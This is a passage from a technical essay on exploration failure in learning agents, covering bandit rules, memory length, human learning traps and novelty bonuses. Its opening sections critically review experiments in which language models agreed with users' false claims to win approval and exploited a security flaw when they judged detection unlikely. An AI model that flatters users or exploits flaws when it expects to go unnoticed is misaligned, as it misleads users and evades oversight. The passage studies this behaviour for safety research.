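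With a separate parameter for each kind of answer, the agent needs much less exploration. Suppose it correctly estimates that agreeing wins approval 60 percent of the time, and its estimate for honesty starts at 40 percent, with the weight of ten past answers. Eleven honest answers with the usual 80 percent approval raise that estimate to 61 percent, and the agent switches to honesty. These answers can be spread over any number of rounds, because results from agreeing don't affect the estimate for honesty. If the agent answers honestly in 1 percent of rounds, it will typically switch after about 1,100 rounds. With the same exploration rate, the one-parameter agent stays at a θ of 0.596 permanently.

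Raising the reward for honest answers doesn't correct an agent's wrong model if the agent never gives one. Even if users approved of every honest answer, an agent that always agreed would still arrive at a θ of 0.6. The higher reward would only reduce the share of honest answers needed to correct the model, from 25 percent to about 17 percent.

### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers did not train the models, which learned only from a prompt listing the action and reward for each of the last ten rounds.

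In the sycophancy experiment, users made false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected them. The prompt told it to maximize a user satisfaction score and to look at what had earned rewards before. The researchers tested a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates, running 50 rounds with 10 random seeds for each combination and scoring the final fifth of each run.

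The results broadly matched the table above. The median rate of agreeing was close to zero for all six models when only honesty won approval more than half the time, and the models almost always agreed when only agreeing did. Results varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and the models switched behavior most often when both were low.

A one-parameter agent would produce these results, but other simple agents would produce similar ones. An agent that repeats whatever just earned a reward and switches after a failure would also switch most when both actions usually fail. A greedy agent with two separate estimates could also get stuck on either action when both usually succeed. Xu and colleagues write that their experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. The experiments count against agents that know every approval rate from the start, but they don't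 establish that the models tie the two rates together. A sharper test would give a model a long record in which a fifth of the answers are honest and do better than the rest. A one-parameter agent would keep agreeing, while a two-parameter agent would switch.

The theorem is about unlimited data, so it also applies poorly to an agent that remembers only ten rounds. With approval rates of 0.6 and 0.8, a one-parameter agent with this memory would often switch to honesty by chance. More than half of the agents that began by agreeing would have tried honesty before the rounds the researchers scored.

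The other experiment concerned deception. The model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it went undetected and losing 100 if it was caught. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score only when the risk of being caught is below 45 percent. The researchers varied the true risk from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points and used three prompts to give the models different beliefs. "Overconfident" models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught, while "pessimistic" models almost never did, even at zero risk. Models told to keep their estimate between 10 and 60 percent fell in between and exploited the flaw less as the risk rose.

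This is weaker evidence than the sycophancy experiment because the prompts largely determined the outcome. The prompt for the overconfident models said that they put the risk below 10 percent and "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that simply follows instructions will ignore its failures. The pessimistic prompt added that safety was the model's highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its beliefs. The experiment shows that prompts can override contrary evidence within 50 rounds, but not that models form such beliefs by themselves or that reinforcement learning would leave them in place.

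### Shaping the model instead of the reward

Xu and colleagues argue from these results that developers should focus less on rewards and more on what an agent can believe. They call this Subjective Model Engineering. In the deception example, an agent that can't put the risk of capture below 45 percent will never choose deception, whatever it experiences. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessing module with a minimum output, training on more examples of failure and caution, or removing the internal circuits that represent low risk.

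The sycophancy example supports part of this argument. The approval rate is 0.6 for agreeing and 0.8 for honesty, so the rewards already favour honesty, but the agent can still settle on agreeing. To rule that out using rewards alone, developers would have to push the approval rate for agreeing below 0.5. Adding a second parameter to the agent's model would let ordinary exploration correct the agent, but this expands what the agent can believe, whereas the proposal for deception restricts it.

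Restricting beliefs has two problems. The protection still depends on rewards, because the 45 percent threshold comes from the payoffs. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 90 percent, and an agent with a minimum risk estimate of 50 percent would start to deceive. The restriction also causes exploration failure by design. Developers may want this for deception, but an agent that must assume a high risk for every unfamiliar action would also reject useful ones, and safe results could never change its estimate.

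The engineering is also still a proposal, and the experiments changed only prompts. Xu and colleagues note that the beliefs of an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, are implicit and entangled, so nobody can simply set a lower limit on one of them.

### Fear of a disaster that never comes

Pessimism can stop an agent from exploring even when the true environment is among those it considers possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, which considers every computable environment. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

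For example, the policy might be "always choose A", where A gives a reward of 0.5. The construction adds an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect, as long as it chooses A. If it ever chooses anything else, all later rewards are 0, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight, say 99 percent, on this environment.

Suppose B actually gives a reward of 1 every time and hell does not exist. On a scale where 1 is the best possible future, trying B is worth at most 0.01 to the agent, because the agent believes there is a 99 percent chance of hell. It therefore chooses A. A's rewards are equally likely whether or not hell exists, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of hell at 99 percent even after a million steps. The agent will try B only if it comes to expect almost nothing from A.

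Unlike the one-parameter agent, this agent needs only one trial of B to correct its model. A reward of 1 from B is impossible in hell, so receiving one would make the agent reject the hell hypothesis at once. But it will never choose to try B.

This example may seem contrived, since nobody would pick such a prior by accident, but it shows that an agent can consider every computable environment and still fail to learn to act well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof by pairing each environment with another that behaves identically under the chosen policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic models are a milder case. They had read that exploiting the flaw was more than 90 percent likely to end in capture, so they hardly ever tested that estimate, even when the risk was zero.

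*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. With a 1 percent chance of drawing an environment without hell, it would eventually try B. This helps only if the disaster is imaginary, and the agent cannot know this before trying B, because its record would look the same if B really did end all reward.

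### People who overlook a feature

People also get stuck this way, even when no outcome depends on chance. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". They trace one kind of trap to selective attention, which normally helps people learn by letting them ignore irrelevant details.

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants saw pictures of bees that differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and chose whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous bee lost 3. A bee was dangerous if it had a particular combination of two of the features, such as six legs and a striped body, and friendly otherwise.

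Someone who loses points to a striped bee with six legs may conclude that six legs mean danger. They then avoid every six-legged bee, including the harmless spotted ones. Every bee they still approach gives a point, so they never see the rule fail. Out of 16 different bees, this person approaches 8 and earns 8 points, while someone who uses both features approaches 12 and earns 12.

When participants saw results only for the bees they approached, fewer than a quarter learned the two-feature rule. Most of those who saw the result for every bee learned it, so people were able to learn the rule, and the missing evidence explains why most of the first group didn't. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful repeat of the first experiment with a slightly smaller effect, 0.46 standard deviations against 0.60 in the original.

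Li and colleagues also repeated the task with 215 adults. In the final test, the odds of using the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule were about four times as high for people who had seen every result as for people who had seen results only for bees they approached. Li and colleagues then reversed the payoffs, so that most bees took away 1 point and only the special combination gave 3. This raised the odds of using the two-feature rule about eightfold among people who saw results only for bees they approached.

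Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay closer attention, but the payoffs could also explain the result. When the payoffs are reversed, a person who goes by legs alone approaches every six-legged bee and loses a point on half of them. The simple rule no longer confirms itself, because these losses repeatedly contradict it.

Seeing every outcome doesn't always correct a false belief. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, points to an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which participants knew how rare a disease was and how accurate a test for it was. They used test results to predict who had the disease and saw the right answer every time, but for up to 200 rounds they kept giving too little weight to how rare the disease was. Participants who saw only the outcomes, without the statistics, formed more accurate beliefs. Bordalo argues that when people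 misjudge what kind of problem they face, more information may not be enough.

A learning trap can also persist after the environment changes. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments with 316 people in which the features that predicted rewards changed partway through. People who had already settled on an incomplete rule were unlikely to notice the change or learn the new rule.

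## Choosing how much weight recent feedback gets

An agent in a changing environment has to give old feedback less weight than recent feedback. Suppose the van program has averaged five years of ring road trips at 40 minutes each, and a permanent detour then doubles the trip to 80 minutes. The program's estimate for the river road is still 70 minutes. If every trip counts equally, the ring road average would need another 3,750 trips, or 15 years of driving, to reach 70. With a constant step size of 0.2, the estimate would pass 70 after seven trips, and the program would send the van along the river road again.

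The same step size made the two-action agent stop choosing B after a few failures. A designer therefore has to decide how quickly old rewards should lose their influence.

### Noise against delay

Suppose the two-action agent has to take B at every step, so that a low estimate can't cut off its evidence. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new reward, which has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the long run, the variance V of the estimate satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + 0.24α², so its spread, or standard deviation, is

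√(0.24α/(2 − α))

If B's true value changes, each trial removes a fraction α of the remaining error in its estimate. The table compares three step sizes, using a normal approximation for the share of time the estimate is below 0.5.

| Step size α | Long-run spread | Share of time below 0.5 | Failures in a row that take a correct estimate below 0.5 | Trials to absorb half of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
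| 0.2 | 0.16 | about 27% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | about 10% | 4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | about 0.2% | 19 | 69 |

B is only 0.1 better than A, and with a step size of 0.2, the ordinary noise in the estimate is larger than that difference. A greedy agent stops choosing B the first time its estimate of B falls below 0.5, and a smaller step size only delays that drop.

Slow learning also loses reward, but the loss is modest. Suppose B's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the agent loses 0.3 per trial until it switches to A. Its expected estimate of B falls below 0.5 after 2, 6 or 29 trials, depending on the step size, so the slowest agent loses about 8.7 in total. An agent stuck on A while B is worth 0.6 loses that much in 87 trials. For a greedy agent, a large step size is worth the risk of getting stuck only if the environment changes often.

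A short memory also helps the agent track changes only in actions it still takes. If action B improves while the agent keeps taking action A, the agent gets no new rewards from B, so its estimate of B stays the same whatever the step size.

Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, found a similar asymmetry in people. Their 525 participants each chose 100 times between a safe button worth 250 points and a risky one worth either 500 or nothing. For one group, the chance of getting 500 rose steadily from 1 percent to 100 percent, and for another it fell from 100 percent to about 1 percent. In the second half, participants who saw only the result of the button they chose picked the better button 67 percent of the time if the risky one had become worse, but 44 percent if it had improved. For participants who saw the results of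 both buttons, the figures were 64 and 52 percent. Missing feedback therefore explains about half of the gap, and people's reluctance to leave a familiar option may explain some of the rest.

The 44 percent figure may understate the problem. The researchers excluded 47 people who had chosen one button more than 95 times, as someone who stopped exploring early would. After the exclusions, the group with an improving button and partial feedback was the smallest, with 54 people compared with 72 to 92 in the other groups.

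Konstantinidis and colleagues also estimated a step size for each participant. With partial feedback, the median was 0.06 when the odds stayed constant, 0.22 when they improved and 0.30 when they worsened. People who adapted well generally had larger step sizes. This supports giving recent rewards more weight in a changing environment. However, the link may be partly an artifact, because the researchers fitted the step sizes to the same choices they used to judge adaptation.

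### Recursive weights and fixed windows

A constant step size α, also called recursive weighting, gradually reduces the weight of old rewards. A fixed window averages the last M rewards and drops older ones. For an action that the agent keeps taking, the two estimates are equally noisy when M = (2 − α)/α, so the step sizes in the table correspond to windows of 9, 39 and 199 rewards.

After the average reward changes, the estimate from a window of 9 moves halfway to the new average in four or five trials and all the way in nine. With the matching step size of 0.2, the estimate moves halfway in about three trials but still has 13 percent of the way to go after nine. The window method has to store every reward in the window, while recursive weighting stores only the current estimate. For most purposes, the choice between the two methods matters much less than the length of the memory.

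*Recency, Consistent Learning, and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2014) finds that recursive weights and a limited memory produce similar beliefs. The preprint, *Learning with Recency Bias* (2013), describes the limited memory in detail. Unlike a window, it can keep an old observation by luck, because the learner overwrites randomly chosen entries with the newest observation. If the learner replaces a share μ of its entries per step on average, its beliefs approach those of recursive weighting with step size μ as the memory grows.

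They also prove a guarantee called universal consistency. Whatever sequence of outcomes occurs, the learner's average payoff eventually comes within a small margin of the average the best single action would have earned against the same outcomes, with recent periods given more weight in both averages. The guarantee requires the learner to randomize its choices slightly and to give the newest observation a weight that is small compared with that randomness. A learner with a very short memory therefore gets a weak guarantee or none.

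The proof also assumes full feedback. An agent that sees only its own rewards can't calculate the rewards the other actions would have produced, so Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee doesn't cover it.

One of their procedures deliberately stops experimenting when all the observations in memory are identical and one action is a clear best response. The learner then takes that action with certainty. A player who still sees the opponents' next moves can do this safely, because any change in their play will show up in memory, but an agent with bandit feedback would not see the change.

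### What to do with an estimate when its evidence is old

Suppose the two-action agent stops taking B when its estimate for B is 0.48. In the usual update rule, old rewards from B lose weight only when the agent takes B again. The estimate can therefore stay at 0.48 forever, even if it depends almost entirely on the last few rewards from B.

Some learning rules make old estimates fade with time instead. Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted a rule that shrinks the estimated value of each unchosen option towards zero at every step. If B's estimate shrank by a tenth per step, it would fall from 0.48 to 0.17 in ten steps, although the agent had learned nothing new about B. If all rewards were negative, the same shrinkage would make B look better and lead the agent to choose it again. Whether this forgetting helps therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

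A better approach is to treat old evidence as missing. The agent's estimate for B stays at 0.48, but the agent becomes less certain of it, so an exploration rule that favours uncertain actions eventually leads it to try B again.

Garivier and Moulines (2008) analyse two rules of this kind in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Both build on the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. In discounted UCB, every past trial loses a fixed share of its weight at each step, even if the agent no longer takes that action. An action's bonus is roughly c/√N, where N is the discounted number of trials of that action and c sets how strongly the agent explores.

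With a discount of 0.99 per step, ten trials count as one after about 229 steps. Suppose those ten trials gave B an average of 0.4, A is known to give 0.5, and the designer has set c low, at 0.1. B's total starts at 0.4 + 0.1/√10, or about 0.43, so the agent takes A. B's average doesn't change while the agent stays away, because discounting shrinks the sum of rewards and the number of trials equally. But after 229 steps the bonus reaches 0.1, which brings B's total to 0.5, and the agent tries B again. A success would raise the average to 0.7, and the agent would stay with B for now. A failure would lower it to 0.2, and the agent wouldn't try B again for about 290 steps.

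Sliding-window UCB counts only trials from the last τ steps, where a step is a choice of either action. Once the last trial of B drops out of the window, the agent has no evidence about B and has to try it again. With two actions, the agent therefore tries each one at least once every τ steps or so, however badly it did before. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that the windowed rule did slightly better than the discounted one in experiments, and both did far better than ordinary UCB when rewards changed.

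Garivier and Moulines show why in a simulation of 10,000 steps. One arm succeeded 50 percent of the time, another 30 percent, and the third 40 percent, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when the third succeeded 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB moved to the third arm quickly when it improved, but took very long to leave it after it got worse. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, a plain average needs another 8,000 trials at 0.4 to fall to 0.5. The bonus for the first arm shortens this wait, but not enough for UCB to switch back quickly. Both forgetting rules switched much sooner, although the researchers had tuned them using the length of the run and the number of changes, which a designer rarely knows.

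### The loss from continued checking

An agent that keeps checking its alternatives loses reward in an environment that never changes. Suppose A also gives uncertain rewards, averaging 0.5. With the simulation's constants and a discount of 0.99, the discounted UCB formula implies that the agent takes A in about 39 percent of steps indefinitely. It loses about 0.04 reward per step, compared with 0.1 for an agent permanently stuck on A. A discount of 0.999 reduces A's share to about 25 percent, because the agent retains more evidence and its estimates are therefore more certain.

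No rule avoids this trade-off. Garivier and Moulines prove that an agent that rarely tries an action would take a long time to notice some change in that action's reward. Roughly, halving the agent's regret in an unchanging environment doubles the minimum regret that a badly timed change can cause. Ordinary UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of time when nothing changes, but almost in proportion to time in some changing environments.

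### Too much weight on early experience

Agents can also rely too much on their earliest experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that store past experiences in a replay buffer and repeatedly train a neural network on them. In one test, an agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 training updates on them and then continued as normal. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

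Nikishin and colleagues gave a failing agent's buffer to a newly initialized copy, which soon came close to the best possible performance. The buffer contained the necessary evidence, but the old network couldn't learn from it, so this problem differs from exploration failure. They therefore proposed resetting parts of the network periodically while keeping the buffer.

An agent that samples its replay buffer evenly still draws early experiences more times in total than later ones. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that if the agent draws one stored experience per step, it will have drawn an experience from step t about ln(N/t) times by step N. After a million steps, it will have drawn an experience from step 1,000 about 6.9 times and one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

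Kang and colleagues reduce the weight of each experience by 0.01 percent per step, down to a fixed minimum. Without the minimum, old experiences eventually had almost no weight, which could harm final performance. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) combines this gradual reduction with extra weight for experiences that the agent still predicts badly.

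Later research has questioned whether early data is the cause. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test of training heavily on a small early sample. The networks' value estimates became enormous, even for the actions in that sample, whereas a network that had only memorized its early data would have estimated those values correctly. Most of the agents could still learn, but slowly. Limiting the size of the network's internal signals let them learn immediately without a reset. Estimates also exploded at arbitrary times during ordinary training with many updates per step. If a network ignores new evidence, the cause may therefore be unstable training, which a shorter memory won't necessarily fix.

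Researchers now also use the term "primacy bias" for language models, whose early experience is the text they learned from before reinforcement learning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easier ones. Long training on hard problems helped models solve new problems but made them lose the ability to solve some easy ones. The risk may depend on model size, since *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that early training on one kind of data impairs later learning more in smaller models.

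### Setting the memory length

Garivier and Moulines derive memory lengths from r, the average number of abrupt changes per step. For rewards between 0 and 1, they use a discount of 1 − √r/4 or a window of 2√(−ln r/r) steps. This gives:

| Average time between changes | Discount per step | Effective memory | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.975 | 40 steps | 43 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.992 | 126 steps | 166 steps |
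| 10,000 steps | 0.9975 | 400 steps | 607 steps |

The best memory length grows roughly with the square root of the time between changes. A designer who overestimates that time by a factor of four therefore makes the memory only about twice as long as it should be. The formulas come from worst-case bounds, so they are starting points to test in simulation. A designer can use them as follows:

1. Estimate how often the environment changes enough to alter which action is best. Past logs can help, as can known events such as price updates or software releases.
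2. Choose a discount or window from the table, and apply it at every step, including steps on which the agent takes something else.
3. Work out how many trials of each action fall within that memory. If the memory is 126 steps and the agent takes B in a tenth of them, its estimate rests on about 13 trials and has a spread of about 0.14. That is too noisy to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably, so the agent needs more trials of B or a longer memory.
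4. Check that what the agent learns will stay true long enough to repay the trials.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) uses a choice between two coins to show that information can expire too quickly to be worth collecting. Heads pays a dollar and tails pays nothing. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and at each step it has a 99 percent chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn the same way. An agent that always tosses the first coin earns an average of 99 cents per step. Thompson sampling acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, so it tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents on average. Versions of Thompson sampling that use a sliding window or discount old results also waste tosses on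 the second coin, because they forget old results but don't account for how long new ones will be useful.

One toss of the second coin loses 49 cents on average. Half the time, it shows that the coin always lands heads, and the coin then earns one extra cent per step for as long as it stays. The toss is therefore worthwhile only if a coin stays for more than about 98 further steps on average.

Exploration takes longer to recover its losses when rewards are noisy, because the agent needs more trials to estimate an option's value. Suppose A averages 0.5 per step, and B has a one in four chance of averaging 0.6 and otherwise averages 0.4. The agent plans to try B 25 times and keep it if at least 13 trials succeed. The trials lose 1.25 in expected reward compared with choosing A, and the resulting choice gains a little under 0.01 per step on average. B's value therefore has to stay the same for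 about another 130 steps before the agent makes up the loss.

Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which reduces exploration of actions whose results soon become outdated. In experiments reported in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it made greedy choices more often than Thompson sampling and still earned more reward, and its advantage was larger when information became outdated faster.

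## Choosing an exploration rule

If new knowledge will stay useful long enough to justify the trials, the designer has to decide how the agent chooses what to try. The simplest rules use random actions, a bonus for uncertainty, random draws from the agent's beliefs, or trials on a schedule. Any of these can lead an agent to retry an action it wrongly dropped, but whether it keeps using that action depends on its memory.

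### Random actions

An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With k actions, it takes that action with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each other action with probability ε/k (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014). With two actions and ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 97.5 percent and 2.5 percent.

Suppose the two-action agent has a step size of 0.2 and Q(B) has fallen to 0.48. The agent tries B in 2.5 percent of steps, and 60 percent of those tries succeed, so a success comes after about 67 steps on average. If no failure comes first, that success raises Q(B) to 0.584 and the agent returns to B. If the next try fails, Q(B) drops to 0.467 and the agent leaves B again.

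The long-run result follows from the fact that Q(B) changes only when the agent tries B. Counted over those trials, the estimate behaves as it would if the agent took B every time, so it is below 0.5 for about 27 percent of them. When it is below 0.5, the next trial takes 40 steps to arrive on average. Otherwise it takes about one. The same calculation for three step sizes gives:

| Step size α | Share of trials with Q(B) below 0.5 | Average steps per trial of B | Share of steps spent on B |
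|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 27% | 11.5 | about 9% |
| 0.05 | about 10% | 5.0 | about 20% |
| 0.01 | about 0.2% | 1.1 | about 90% |

The agent with the shortest memory performs poorly however much it explores. At a step size of 0.2, the best ε is about 0.76, and even then the agent takes B in only 53 percent of steps, barely more than the 50 percent it would reach by choosing at random. So the designer has to set the exploration rule and the memory length together.

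Reducing ε over time makes a short memory more dangerous, because each new drop in the better arm's estimated value lasts longer than the one before. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 agents with a step size of 0.05 and a slowly shrinking ε. One arm gave an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the other always gave 0. All the agents began with correct estimates but ended up choosing the arm that gave 0. Vivanti and colleagues got most agents to choose the better arm by adding noise to the other arm's rewards, so that its estimate sometimes fell too. The noise helps agents leave the worse arm but gives them no information about the better one.

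With a plain average, Q(B) settles at 0.6 and the agent eventually takes B in 97.5 percent of steps. It still loses 0.0025 per step indefinitely, so a constant ε can guarantee only regret that grows in proportion to time. *Online Learning* (2018) gives a schedule for shrinking ε so that regret grows with the logarithm of time, but the designer has to know a lower limit on the gap between the best action and the rest. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* keeps ε fixed in its experiments, citing a 2005 study by Vermorel and Mohri that found no practical advantage in shrinking it.

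A designer who knows only the number of steps T can set ε to about T^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million steps. According to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), regret then grows like T^(2/3), and this rate doesn't improve on easier problems. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that with better rules, regret grows like the square root of T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000. Random exploration does worse because it tries hopeless actions as often as promising ones.

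### A bonus for uncertainty

The standard upper-confidence rule, UCB1, takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action. Each trial of an action shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of neglected actions slowly grow. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the rule therefore tries even a bad arm infinitely often, at a rate that keeps regret logarithmic.

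In the two-action example, A's value is known, so only B needs a bonus. If B failed on every trial from the start, the agent would switch to A only after 27 failures, and it would try B again within a few steps. The chance of 27 straight failures is about 2 in 100 billion.

This persistence wastes many trials if B is worse. If B were worth 0.4, its total would stay above 0.5 until the agent had tried it about 200 × ln t times, or about 1,840 trials in the first 10,000 steps and 2,760 in the first million. The formal guarantee is also weak early on. For two arms with a gap of Δ, it limits regret to about 8 ln t / Δ. Until about step 7,000, with a gap of 0.1, this limit is higher than the regret from always choosing the worse arm.

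The bonus fails badly when combined with a short memory. It shrinks with every trial, as if the estimate depended on all of them, but with a step size of 0.2 the estimate depends on only the last few. Suppose the agent has taken B on each of its first 1,000 steps, so the bonus is about 0.12, and Q(B) is 0.6. Three failures in a row lower Q(B) to 0.307, and the agent switches to A. B's bonus then grows so slowly that the agent would not try B again for more than 100 million steps. Garivier and Moulines's discounted bonus avoids this because it discounts old trials in the count as well as old rewards.

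### Draws from the agent's beliefs

In a bandit problem, an agent using Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws a value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for the Contextual Bandit* (2020) describes the usual version for rewards of 0 or 1, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the agent's belief about an action is a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which is wide when the agent has few results and narrows as more arrive.

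If B fails four times at the start, the chance that its draw exceeds 0.5 is (1/2)⁵, so the agent tries B about once in 32 steps. That chance stays the same while the agent takes A, so the agent is certain to try B again eventually. The ideal agents described earlier could stop for good because they weighed each trial against discounted future rewards, which posterior sampling doesn't do.

The rule also stops wasting trials on an action once the evidence against it is strong. After B succeeds in 40 of 100 trials, the agent tries it in about 2.3 percent of steps. After B succeeds in 400 of 1,000, the agent tries it less than once in a billion steps. An agent with ε = 0.05 would still try B in 2.5 percent of steps.

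*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves that regret bounds for upper-confidence rules can be converted into bounds for posterior sampling. This guarantee is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it does not cover an agent whose prior is badly chosen or whose model cannot represent the true environment. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) extends the approach to problems in which actions affect later options.

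*Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (2024) lists several drawbacks of posterior sampling. The bounds for the most widely applicable version contain large constants, which makes its behaviour over short runs hard to predict. The agent also keeps drawing a sample for every action even after its beliefs have settled, and each draw can take a lot of computation when the beliefs have no simple formula.

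Designers often add required trials as a safeguard. *Ballad* (2026) uses posterior sampling to route work among language models that search for better problem-solving heuristics. It treats rewards as normally distributed, which is an approximation because it clips them at zero. Before sampling, it tries every option a minimum number of times in a warm-up phase.

### Trials on a schedule

The simplest schedule runs all the required trials at the start, then commits to the action that performed best. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) lists this as explore-then-commit, and Slivkins proves a T^(2/3) regret bound for it, the same rate as for ε-greedy. In the two-action example, an agent that commits after 100 trials of B has a 1.7 percent chance of settling on A, compared with 3.5 percent for one that stays greedy after the same trials. The greedy agent's chance is higher because it can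 still drop B during a later unlucky run. However, a committed agent will not notice if the environment changes.

Repeating the trials solves that. Suppose every 1,000 steps the agent tries B 25 times in a row, averages only those 25 rewards, and keeps the better action until the next block. If B is worth 0.6, a block favours it 85 percent of the time, so the agent spends about 85 percent of its steps on B. The blocks use the same share of steps for probes as ε = 0.05, under which the agent with a step size of 0.2 spent only 9 percent of its steps on B. Most of the improvement comes from memory. The agent bases its decision on 25 rewards and keeps to it, so a single failure can't reverse it.

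A schedule also limits how old the evidence can get, and an overseer can check that the agent has kept to it. By contrast, random probes at 2.5 percent of steps leave a 0.6 percent chance that any given 200 steps pass without one. But a schedule gives as many trials to hopeless actions as to promising ones, and fixed times can produce a biased sample. If the van program tried the river road every Monday and a market blocked it on Mondays, every trial would give a misleading result. Choosing the start of each block at random within its interval avoids this bias.

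### When the evidence lies many steps away

Suppose the van could save an hour on a road that it can reach only by making five unfamiliar turns, each of which looks worse than the usual one. An agent with ε = 0.05 makes each turn with probability 0.025, so the chance that it makes all five in one morning is about 1 in 100 million.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, explain that learning times under ε-greedy can grow exponentially with the number of states. They show the same for agents that take an action only if its immediate result is informative, since early steps may reveal nothing by themselves. Reliable learning needs what they call deep exploration, in which an agent takes several steps that are uninformative or reduce its reward because they lead to information later.

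Randomized value functions extend posterior sampling to whole sequences of actions. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one plausible value function, which assigns a value to every action in every state, and acts greedily on it until the episode ends. Suppose each episode is a van's morning route, an unfamiliar road is five turns away, and one draw in ten makes that road look best. The van then reaches the road on one morning in ten. If the agent made a new, independent draw at every turn, the van would get there on one morning in 100,000. Osband and colleagues criticize a 1998 method for resampling at every step in this way.

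For problems small enough to list every state, there is a proven regret bound of roughly H√(SAHL), with S states, A actions, and L episodes of H steps each. This is within a factor of √H of a known lower limit for any algorithm, but the two aren't directly comparable because the bound is an average over environments and the lower limit concerns the worst one. Large problems need approximations, such as training ten value networks and picking one at random before each episode.

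### Novelty bonuses and unpredictable distractions

Another way to draw an agent towards distant evidence is to give it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent then maximizes r + βb, where r is the ordinary reward, b is the bonus and β sets the bonus's weight. The agent learns the value of later bonuses in the same way as later rewards, so it can plan a route of several steps to an unfamiliar state.

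In a large environment almost every state is new, so the designer has to decide which states count as similar. Osband and colleagues argue that an exploration bonus works well only if this choice suits the task. A common alternative is to reward prediction errors, because an agent tends to predict badly where it has little experience. But an agent also predicts badly where outcomes are random, however much experience it has. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that stays in front of a TV showing static.

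Such a bonus can also distort what the agent finally learns. Suppose action A earns 0.5, while action C earns 0.4 and shows a random picture each time. If the picture keeps earning a bonus of 0.15, C will total 0.55 and the agent will always prefer it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, and that bonuses that don't distinguish randomness from the agent's lack of knowledge may never do so.

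Disagreement between models better distinguishes gaps in the agent's knowledge from randomness in the environment. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, trained several models of the environment and sent the agent where their predictions conflicted. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one model gives a coin a 100% chance of landing heads and another gives it a 100% chance of landing tails, the average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both models predict 50–50, the disagreement is 0, so this rule doesn't direct the agent to the coin.

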